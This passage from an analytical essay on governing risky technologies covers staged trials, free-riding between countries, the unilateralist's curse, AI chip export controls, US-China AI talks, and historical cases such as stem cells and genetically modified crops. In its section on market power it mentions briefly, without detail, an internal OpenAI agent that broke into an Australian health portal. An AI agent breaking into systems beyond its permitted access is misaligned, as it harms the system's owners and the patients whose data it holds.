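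If a country can withdraw the technology, learning by doing is a reason to adopt it early. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 40 percent chance that the technology is harmful and also does 30 of damage in each period. In the first period the country can expect to lose 2, because 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. But full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the country withdraws it. If it is safe, the country gains another 10 in the second period, and the 60 percent chance of this is worth 6. Adopting is therefore worth 4 overall, before discounting. A country that waited would avoid the expected loss in the first period but would still not know in the second whether the technology was safe.

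If the country cannot withdraw the technology, whether it should wait depends on what it would do if it had no prospect of learning more. An optimistic government would adopt the technology based on what it already knows, and a pessimistic one would not. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period use in Gans's model.

| How people learn of harms | The country can withdraw the technology | The country cannot withdraw it |
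|---|---|---|
| From real use | More use | Optimist: less use. Pessimist: sometimes more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist: less use. Pessimist: no change |

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans accepts that regulators can test drugs and building materials before release, because these behave much the same afterwards. He doubts that such testing works when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot makes homework harder to grade, but not how teachers and students will adapt over several years. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

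Staged admission falls between the two rows, since a trial is real use on a small scale. Taken literally, Gans's model makes small trials nearly worthless, because 1 percent of full use gives a 1 percent chance of finding the harm. This undervalues trials of machines that often injure a particular kind of patient. Forty machines are enough to reveal such a fault if somebody records every injury, and may reveal it sooner than a hundred thousand machines without records. The model is closer to the truth for a rare fault or a change in the whole job market. Gans's practical advice is closer to staged admission than his model suggests. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

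### Leaving the trial to somebody else

A country can also learn from its neighbours' trials, which gives it a reason not to run its own. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model this with two districts, which can be states in a federation or independent countries. Each district chooses a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. After seeing both results, each keeps its own policy or copies the other's.

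Suppose the two countries are identical, an experiment costs 40, and it succeeds half the time. A success is worth 100 to any country that uses it. A country on its own would run the experiment, since the expected benefit of 50 exceeds the cost. If its neighbour is already running one, a second experiment helps only when the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. The second experiment is then worth 25 to the country, less than the 40 it costs, so the country waits to copy its neighbour. But the experiment would also be worth 25 to the neighbour, and since the total of 50 exceeds the cost, it should have gone ahead.

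Callander and Harstad's main finding is that a country that wants its neighbours to experiment too, instead of free-riding on its results, can choose a policy they will not want to copy, even if it would have preferred a different one. A health ministry might, for instance, test nursing machines only in a form that suits its own hospitals. The more alike two countries are, the stronger the temptation to free-ride, and the further apart they push their experiments. Similar countries, which could learn most from each other, may therefore end up running trials that are of little use to each other.

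Callander and Harstad think that a central government in a federation can help by announcing that it will eventually impose one policy on everybody. Some districts will end up with a policy they like less, but each now has a reason to choose a policy that could win and to make it succeed, because the others would then have to adopt it. Callander says such guidance is needed "to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015). Independent countries have no government above them to do this, though the European Union can do something similar for its members.

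The model leaves out cross-border harm. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised federations because one state could try a new policy "without risk to the rest of the country". Callander and Harstad object that the other states may not benefit from the experiment. With a technology like AI, it is also doubtful that others would be free of risk. A country that runs a careful trial gives its neighbours knowledge and exposes them to little harm, but they don't pay it for this. If a country instead allows wide use and measures little, it may export much of the harm and little of the knowledge, and nobody charges it for the harm. This pushes the world towards too few good trials and too much early use.

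In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen list both risk aversion and free-riding as reasons officials avoid trials. They argue that Americans still put too much faith in the states as laboratories, and stress that policy experiments vary in rigour, for example in whether anyone controls for other causes of the result.

### Objections to waiting

The trial in the example above always gave the right answer, but real trials miss things, especially harms that appear only at scale. With H at 200, a three-year trial is worth the loss of 24 only if it would catch a harmful technology more than 60 percent of the time.

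One remedy is to make the later stages large, such as a whole region for several years, and to keep measuring after the last licence. A cautious country can also watch what happens in permissive ones. Neither remedy helps with an irreversible harm that appears only when the whole world uses a technology. Early adoption does not help either, because the country learns of the harm too late to act. For such harms it matters more to keep withdrawal possible, in the nursing example by keeping the nursing schools open. Gans recommends two other precautions: paying in advance for ways to limit the damage, such as better cyber-security, and funding alternative designs, so that there is something to switch to.

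Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. If officials take two years to act on the results, the three-year wait becomes five years and the loss from waiting rises to 40, equal to the harm it avoids. With any further delay, waiting does more harm than good, even if the trial went perfectly. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax gradually disappears as the fear of disaster fades, provided that society learns fast enough, but legislators seldom repeal taxes or restrictions so smoothly. A sunset clause helps by making officials defend a rule if they want to keep it. Adopting a technology without waiting can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools have taken up chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that students learn less.

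The objection with the most moral force is that delay harms people. The figure of 24 is an average. If the technology is safe, which is the most likely case, people lose the full 30, and if it is a medical treatment, some of them die. These victims are easy to overlook. A patient injured by a new machine can sue and talk to reporters, but a patient who dies because the machine came too late usually can't know that it would have saved them. Officials who fear blame will therefore tend to wait too long.

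The calculation does count these victims, because it measures the losses from waiting on the same scale as the harm. With H at 100, the country does better to adopt at once. The calculation does not settle whether a government is more responsible for deaths from something it allowed than for deaths from something it held back, and people who disagree about that will choose different values for H. Staged admission can reduce the losses from waiting by giving access first to the people with the most to gain and the least to lose, as Britain did when it reserved mitochondrial replacement for women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. Staging works less well for software, because people can easily copy it.

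## Would every country hold back, or would some break ranks?

Even if almost every country waited for trial results, one exception could be enough to bring a technology into the world. Suppose each of the world's 195 countries has a 1 percent chance of allowing some dangerous technology, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.99^195, or about 86 percent.

The chance that at least one country breaks ranks depends heavily on the number of separate decisions. If only five countries have the engineers and money to build the technology, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If every country copies one leader, it is 1 percent. Governments can reconsider, so the table includes a column in which each decision comes up again every year for 20 years, with the same 1 percent chance each time.

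| Separate decisions | Chance that at least one country allows it | Chance over 20 yearly decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% |
| 1, copied by all | 1% | 18% |

The last column is too pessimistic if countries that refuse once tend to keep refusing. It also leaves out the danger that, as a technology gets cheaper, more countries usually become able to build it.

A single permissive country matters little to other countries if the harm stays within its borders, but far more if the harm spreads or if the country grows so fast that others feel they have to follow.

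### The most optimistic government decides for everyone

A government might allow a harmful technology out of selfishness, as in the earlier example of a small country that bears little of the harm. It might also do so by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for the world. Each one estimates the value of some step and takes it if the estimate is above zero. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but one actor is enough to take the step, so whether it happens depends on the highest estimate. The more actors there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

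In their model V is the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The chance that a given actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one is then

p = 1 − F(−V)

and with N actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as in the opening example. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, each actor has a 16 percent chance of getting it wrong. With four actors the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. An individual error rate of 1 percent corresponds to a V of about −2.3. So a technology that 99 governments in 100 would correctly judge to be harmful would still probably get through if 195 of them judged it separately.

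Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and hardly anyone did. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an object is worth, because the winner is often the person who overestimated it most. Similarly, if every other capable government has looked at this technology and refused it, a minister's own estimate of its value is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far to correct when good and bad steps are equally likely and everybody follows the same rule. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate of the step's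 value exceeds 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

Actors can also share their evidence or take a majority vote. Deferring to the law works inside a country, but between countries it recreates the problem, because the most optimistic country will have the most permissive law. Scientists have sometimes held back without any law. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The field was small, and the halt lasted less than a year, until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

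Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the curse is not a flaw in collective action for every kind of agent, because those who allow for their own fallibility do much better. Governments may not be such agents, since a leader who is alone in wanting a technology can easily conclude that everyone else is timid.

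### Why countries often decide alike

The 86 percent figure assumes that countries decide independently, but often they don't. In *The World Forager Elite*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asks why, if dozens of nations compete, one nation's refusal doesn't make the others keener to go ahead. He points to similar rules across the world on aircraft, radio spectrum, prediction markets and human cloning. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against cloning, but it did not.

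Hanson's explanation is that elites everywhere talk to one another and form a common opinion, which regulators then follow. Regulators get far more blame for a failed policy if it differed from everyone else's. He compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who acts differently loses status.

If he is right, the world is closer to the last row of the table than the first, and a lone exception is much less likely. But a shared decision can change everywhere at once. Hanson's example is the start of the Covid pandemic, when health authorities planned to treat the virus like earlier ones, but most adopted lockdowns and masks within weeks. An elite that came to favour permissive adoption could spread that view just as quickly. Hanson also thinks this uniformity leaves the world with too few experiments to find out which policies work best.

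Hanson's evidence consists of examples, some of which have other explanations, as he partly accepts. The major powers may have discouraged nuclear power abroad because it is close to weapons technology. In a technology's early years only a few countries may be able to pursue it, and latecomers often copy their rules. Governments may also choose the same policy because they face the same facts. Hanson rejects this last explanation because many of the common policies look wrong to him, but that reason will persuade only readers who agree with him about the policies.

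Human cloning shows both the strength and the limits of his case. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and nobody has verifiably cloned a person since. No binding world treaty forbids it, although the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. Britain and China both prohibit cloning babies, but they voted against the declaration because it also condemned cloning embryos for research. The United States has no federal statute against human cloning, yet no American clinic has produced a cloned child. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is unlikely to be purely technical.

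However, countries had little temptation to allow human cloning. Few people want a clone, the technique was unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), and a country that cloned people would gain neither wealth nor power. A technology with a large payoff would be a harder test of restraint.

In human challenge trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show within weeks whether the vaccine works. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies handle powerful technologies, estimates that such trials could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion in the Covid pandemic and saved between 100,000 and a million lives. No country used them to test the first Covid vaccines in 2020. Britain approved a challenge study in February 2021, and researchers infected 36 young volunteers to study the course of the infection, but by then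 people were already getting vaccines. Hanson wrote that authorities everywhere had rejected challenge trials, which was true for 2020 but not afterwards.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its most relevant case for the unilateralist's curse is geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions a year or more. One large country could therefore afford to cool the planet for everyone, and would profit, but none has done so.

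AI Impacts attributes this to a lack of research into the risks. Most climate scientists oppose such research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. This opposition works like a ban that also covers trials. Small actors have still gone against the consensus. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, which had no rule against it. The amount was far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban soon afterwards.

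Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a list of examples to argue that valuable technologies are less inevitable than people think. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody was trying to slow down penicillin, but 11 years passed between Alexander Fleming's first observation of the mould in 1928 and a serious attempt to turn it into a drug.

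Grace also argues that people can act alike without a world government. Hardly anyone eats sand, because they know it would do them no good, or walks around in Victorian dress, because others would find it odd. If governments clearly understood that a certain AI system would destroy whoever built it, they would not need a treaty to avoid building it. Grace accepts that somebody might still build such a system by mistake, which is the case where the curse applies.

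Grace and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how common it is. The lists may also leave out cases, because people rarely write histories of machines that nobody built. The cases do show that sometimes no country goes first, even when at least one is able to and the profit would be large.

### Where countries broke ranks

On 11 August 2020 Russia became the first country to register a Covid vaccine for general use. The developers had tested the vaccine, Sputnik V, on 76 people and had not yet begun a large trial. China had approved a vaccine for its armed forces in June, also without results from a large trial. American and European regulators waited for those results before approving vaccines.

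Russia gained little from going first. It began large-scale public vaccination in December 2020, days before Britain. An interim analysis in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, although outside scientists questioned the data. Dozens of countries authorised Sputnik V, but the World Health Organization and the European Union's medicines regulator did not. Many Russians distrusted the vaccine, and by the autumn of 2021 only about a third of the population was fully vaccinated. Still, the case shows that a government will break with world opinion when the problem is urgent and success would bring prestige, and both conditions would hold for transformative AI.

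Often a company makes the first move by taking an activity to the place with the lightest rules, which is called *regulatory arbitrage*. John Zhang did this when he transferred an embryo in Mexico, and Uber did it when it trucked its self-driving cars to Arizona. Arizona had chosen to allow the cars, but Mexico had made no decision about Zhang's procedure.

The opening calculation is weak because it gives each country a 1 percent chance of allowing the technology, which treats refusal as the default. In fact, a new activity is legal until a government forbids it, and a company can search every country for one that hasn't. Governments sometimes close the gap once they notice it, as Mexico did with the balloons, but they may notice too late if the technology cannot be undone or recalled.

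### What can hold a country back?

A country or company that breaks ranks usually wants to sell something, and this gives large markets some power over it. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels Effect* in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. The European Union has hundreds of millions of prosperous consumers, strict rules and officials able to enforce them. Consumers, unlike factories, cannot easily move to escape the rules. If a company also finds it cheaper to make one version of its product worldwide, it will follow the European rules even where no law requires it. Bradford's examples include chemicals and the handling of personal data.

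AI is least likely to meet the last condition. A company can offer a different version of a program in Europe, or launch it there later, for much less than a car maker would pay for a second production line. The threat of losing market access also doesn't restrain owners who never sell their software. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health portal was an internal one, and a government that used AI for its own research or its army would have no foreign customers to lose.

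Treaties can bind governments directly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but more than sixty years later there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, as are alliances that gave many countries protection without a bomb of their own. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Having four countries outside a treaty may be tolerable for a weapon that states hope never to use, but it would be too many for a technology that does worldwide damage once anyone adopts it.

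A treaty can also fail if every country has to ratify it before it takes effect, because the country with the lowest opinion of it can then block it for all. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the curse in reverse. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoided this problem by taking effect once enough large users had joined. It also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with those that stayed out.

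### Controlling the chips

The third method is to control an input the technology needs. Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of advanced chips. American companies design most of them, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments that control these supplies can reduce the number of countries able to build such a model from 195 to a handful, which would move the world from the first row of the table towards the second.

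The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around this by renting the chips over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia, where they were legal. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates such remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

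On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this form of regulatory arbitrage. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives certain foreign companies computing power above a threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in Macau, China, Russia or any of 20 other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

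Suppliers have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to restricted companies, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, because American officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from those countries. The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department may restrict exports to the United States from countries that tolerate evasion, so the threat is again the loss of market access.

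Enforcement has been uneven. The Singapore company Megaspeed was suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not added it. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, some of the most advanced chips have got past the controls.

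Chip controls have two further limits. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the controls do little once someone has published a powerful model for anyone to download. They also give the countries they target a reason to make their own chips. President Trump acknowledged in November that China will develop its own if the United States refuses to sell, as Global Times reports in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The controls may therefore keep the number of capable countries low for some years and then raise it.

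More fundamentally, the United States uses the controls to protect its lead. They slow China and leave American companies free to go as fast as they like. The countries that control the supply chain could also use it to enforce a common limit, but only if they accepted the limit themselves.

### Would the leaders slow down together?

Some of the people building AI have asked for a common limit. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

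A company can admit evaluators whether or not its rivals do. Slowing down alone is much riskier, because a competitor that keeps going may win its customers and take the lead. An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese companies.

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House used "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government used "China-US AI Dialogue".

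Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, and to guard against misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could reduce the honest errors behind the unilateralist's curse. If Chinese testers found a dangerous ability in a model and showed American officials how to look for it, the two governments would be less likely to disagree about the risk.

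Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the chip rule. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, while China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He did not describe a way to check this, which would be hard because a weapon can look the same from outside whether a person or a program gives the order.

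None of these agreements, as announced, limits what companies in either country may build or sell. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, and that "whoever wins SI wins".

The opening calculation estimates the chance that one reluctant country gives in. But the two countries best able to build advanced AI are already competing to do so, and other governments have little means of stopping them. A joint slowdown would require each to believe that the other was keeping to it. The alert channel and the exchange of testing methods might help build that trust, but neither government has yet offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

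## Have cautious countries fallen behind in the past?

Countries that got new technologies late have usually been poorer, but caution was seldom the main reason for the delay. When government policy did cause the delay, the harm varied widely. American limits on stem cell funding set researchers back a few years. Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops cost its farmers a modest amount and probably cost its seed industry more. Japan's long isolation ended when American warships arrived near its capital, and the country took half a century to escape the treaties that followed.

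### How long technologies take to arrive

An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention, or its first use anywhere, and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated these lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using data on 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

Old records seldom show when a country first used a technology, but they often show how much the country used it each year. Comin and Hobijn estimated the starting date from the shape of the curve these figures trace over time. Adjusted for a country's income, use tends to rise steeply when a technology is new and more slowly later. If Argentina's steamship tonnage is still rising steeply in a year when America's has levelled off, Argentina probably started later. Comin and Hobijn fitted the American curve first, because they trusted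 the American data most, and then found the starting date that best fitted the curve for each of the other countries. They counted from a steamboat patent of 1788 and estimated that the United States adopted steamships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

These dates reflect a pattern of growth rather than the arrival of the first ship. Japan owned steamships in the 1850s, but the model fits its record badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. The method gave precise and plausible estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

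*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) found that countries adopted a new technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier version of the paper gave 47 years. This lag has become much shorter over time. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For every decade later that a technology was invented, its lag was 4.3 years shorter on average.

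Comin and Hobijn then used a growth model to estimate how much lags in adopting technology reduce income. They assumed that productivity at the frontier grows by 1.4 percent a year and that 30 percent of income goes to the owners of capital. Each year of delay then lowers income per person by about 0.014 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2 percent. A country that got every technology ten years after the United States would be about 18 percent poorer. They compared the model's predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries and concluded that lags account for at least a quarter of the income differences between them.

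A country can also adopt a technology early but hardly use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) measured both how long countries took to adopt technologies (the lag) and how intensively they then used them. They found that poor countries' lags have moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use has widened. Lags explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the work to 31 technologies. It finds an average lag of 41 years and that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

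When a government admits a technology in stages, the date of the first licence may therefore matter less than how soon it grants later ones. If a country licenses a machine early but never allows it outside three hospitals, its adoption lag is short even though it makes little use of the machine.

Neither study shows how much of the delay regulation caused. Comin and Hobijn say that explaining the lags was beyond the goals of their paper, and their model combines all obstacles, including war, colonial rule, poverty, a shortage of engineers and cautious laws, into a single cost of adoption. Fixed differences between countries directly explain only 18 percent of the variation in lags, while differences between technologies explain 54 percent. Another 11 percent is shared between the two, and 17 percent is unexplained. The 18 percent would include the effect of a government being wary of everything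 new, along with the effects of all other national obstacles. If a government resisted only one technology, the effect would mostly fall in the unexplained part.

The income estimate has a similar weakness. Rich countries can afford new machines sooner, so higher income may cause some of the shorter lags. The figure of a quarter also assumes that the model is right about the lags' effects. To learn what a policy did, researchers need a case where the rules changed suddenly in one field and stayed the same in a similar one.

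### American stem cells

In August 2001, US President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin had isolated these cells three years earlier, and scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. Federal money could pay for research on the cell lines that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. States, companies and private donors could still pay for any of this work.

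Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared how often scientists in the United States and scientists elsewhere cited 16 important papers from before the decision in each later year. America's share of citations might have fallen anyway as other countries invested more in science, so they also tracked a similar field that the policy did not affect. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998 and seemed about as promising, and few laboratories could switch from one field to the other.

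By this comparison, American work on embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 percent below what Furman and colleagues would have expected. The shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. The low point came in 2003, and by 2007 they could no longer detect a clear difference from other countries.

The recovery was uneven. The 25 leading American universities fell about 33 percent short on average and recovered almost completely, while other American institutions fell 46 percent short and recovered only in part. Rich universities could raise private money, but it took time, partly because laboratories with federal grants had to keep privately and federally funded work physically separate. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. State money mostly came too late to explain the rebound. Scientists also worked with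 colleagues in countries with looser rules, and American papers with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001.

The shortfall was already large in 2001, so part of it may not have come from the policy. The decision came in August that year, and a paper usually takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election had already put scientists off, and they cannot separate its effect from the policy's. The result also depends on the comparison. Measured against other stem cell research, American work on embryonic cells was clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could move into other stem cell fields, which would hide some of the loss.

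Papers and citations also don't directly measure treatments for patients. Before President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009, scientists had learned to make similar cells without using embryos. Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells in 2006, and teams in Japan and Wisconsin did the same with human cells in 2007. A country that had fallen behind on embryonic cells could use the new method as soon as it appeared.

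The American case shows how a fairly mild restriction affects a country with extensive scientific resources. It is weak evidence about the effects of a full ban, or about a country with only one good laboratory and no private donors.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and many of its members later banned cultivation. Its farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports large amounts of modified soybeans for animal feed, so its livestock farmers have used a technology that its crop farmers mostly could not.

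The two main kinds of genetic modification in crops are insect resistance, which makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain pests, and herbicide tolerance, which lets it survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field. Both protect the harvest from damage, but neither raises what the plant could yield in perfect conditions.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, the modified crops yielded 22 percent more than unmodified crops, needed 37 percent less pesticide and raised farmers' profits by 68 percent. Insect resistance raised yields by about 25 percent and herbicide tolerance by about 9 percent. Only insect resistance reduced pesticide use.

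Klümper and Qaim also looked for bias. Studies with industry funding did not report significantly larger yield gains, and field trials showed smaller gains than surveys of working farms. Papers in academic journals reported gains about 12 percentage points higher than other publications did. Klümper and Qaim think poor quality in some of the other publications is a more likely explanation than journals preferring striking results. Meta-analyses usually give more weight to more precise studies, but Klümper and Qaim could not do this because many studies did not report their sample sizes.

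*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reported a less impressive result for the United States. The committee examined national yields of the same three crops before, during and after the switch. According to a passage quoted by the Nature Institute, it found no significant change in how fast yields were rising.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Klümper and Qaim compared fields with and without the modified crops, while the academies' committee also looked for a change in the national yield trend. If modified seed raises yields by 9 percent and farmers take 15 years to switch, the gain is about 0.6 percent a year, whereas the drought of 2012 alone cut American maize yields by about a sixth. A critic of the usual reading, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, similarly argues that many factors affect yields each year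 and a gain from one can be hard to see. Still, if the crops had transformed American farming, the national figures would probably have shown it.

Europe also had less to gain than the averages suggest. Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones, and profit gains were 60 points higher. Pests do more damage in the tropics, where many farmers have fewer other ways to control them.

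Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, avoided some of the problems of farm studies by using yields for whole countries. Modified seed became available for only some crops, and earlier in some countries than in others, so they could compare yields across crops, countries and time. They too found higher yields with modified crops, especially in poor countries. Without these crops, the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland to match its 2019 output. They estimate that bans on cultivation have limited the global gain to a third of its potential, and that poor countries would gain most from lifting them.

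Poor countries had the most to lose from bans on genetically modified crops, though it was rich countries that had made such caution respectable. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused genetically modified maize that the United States had offered as aid. Its government cited doubts about safety and feared that modified seed would spread into local fields and endanger exports to Europe. Zambia made the choice itself, but European rules made accepting the maize riskier for its exports.

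In hindsight, Europe seems to have avoided little harm by waiting, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1998. A National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It did regard the weeds and insects that had evolved resistance as a major problem for farmers.

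The longest-lasting loss may be in industry. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance of the technology in much of Europe. A government cannot bring back a research centre as easily as a farmer can buy new seed for the next season.

Europe has relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants, which often contain no genes from another species. The old law, from 2001, predated the new editing methods and treated most edited plants like other genetically modified organisms. The European Parliament approved a replacement on 17 June 2026, and it came into force on 16 July (Brunton 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*).

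The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. If the changes could also have come from conventional breeding, authorities check that the plant qualifies and then treat it like any conventional plant. According to the European Commission, plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move towards judging a plant by its final genetic make-up rather than the method used to produce it. The rules also cover imports.

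Most of the new EU rules on gene-edited crops will not apply until July 2028, five years after the European Commission proposed the change and 16 years after scientists first described the best-known editing tool, CRISPR. The Commission was still collecting comments on the detailed rules in September 2026. The change does not loosen the rules for older kinds of modified crop, despite three decades of use elsewhere.

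### Japan and the gun

The most famous story of a country that gave up a technology is about guns in Japan. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga defeat the cavalry of the Takeda clan at Nagashino in 1575. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil wars in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns until 1867.

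According to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the shogunate then brought gunmaking under central control from 1607, let smiths work only with its permission and later ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin gave several reasons. Japan had a much larger warrior class than any European country, and its members disliked a weapon with which a peasant could kill a trained swordsman. Swords were marks of honour and works of art, while guns were associated with foreigners. The islands were also hard to invade, so the rulers could safely let their weapons fall behind. Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind, and wanted to show that a society could turn away from an advanced weapon and still make progress in other ways.

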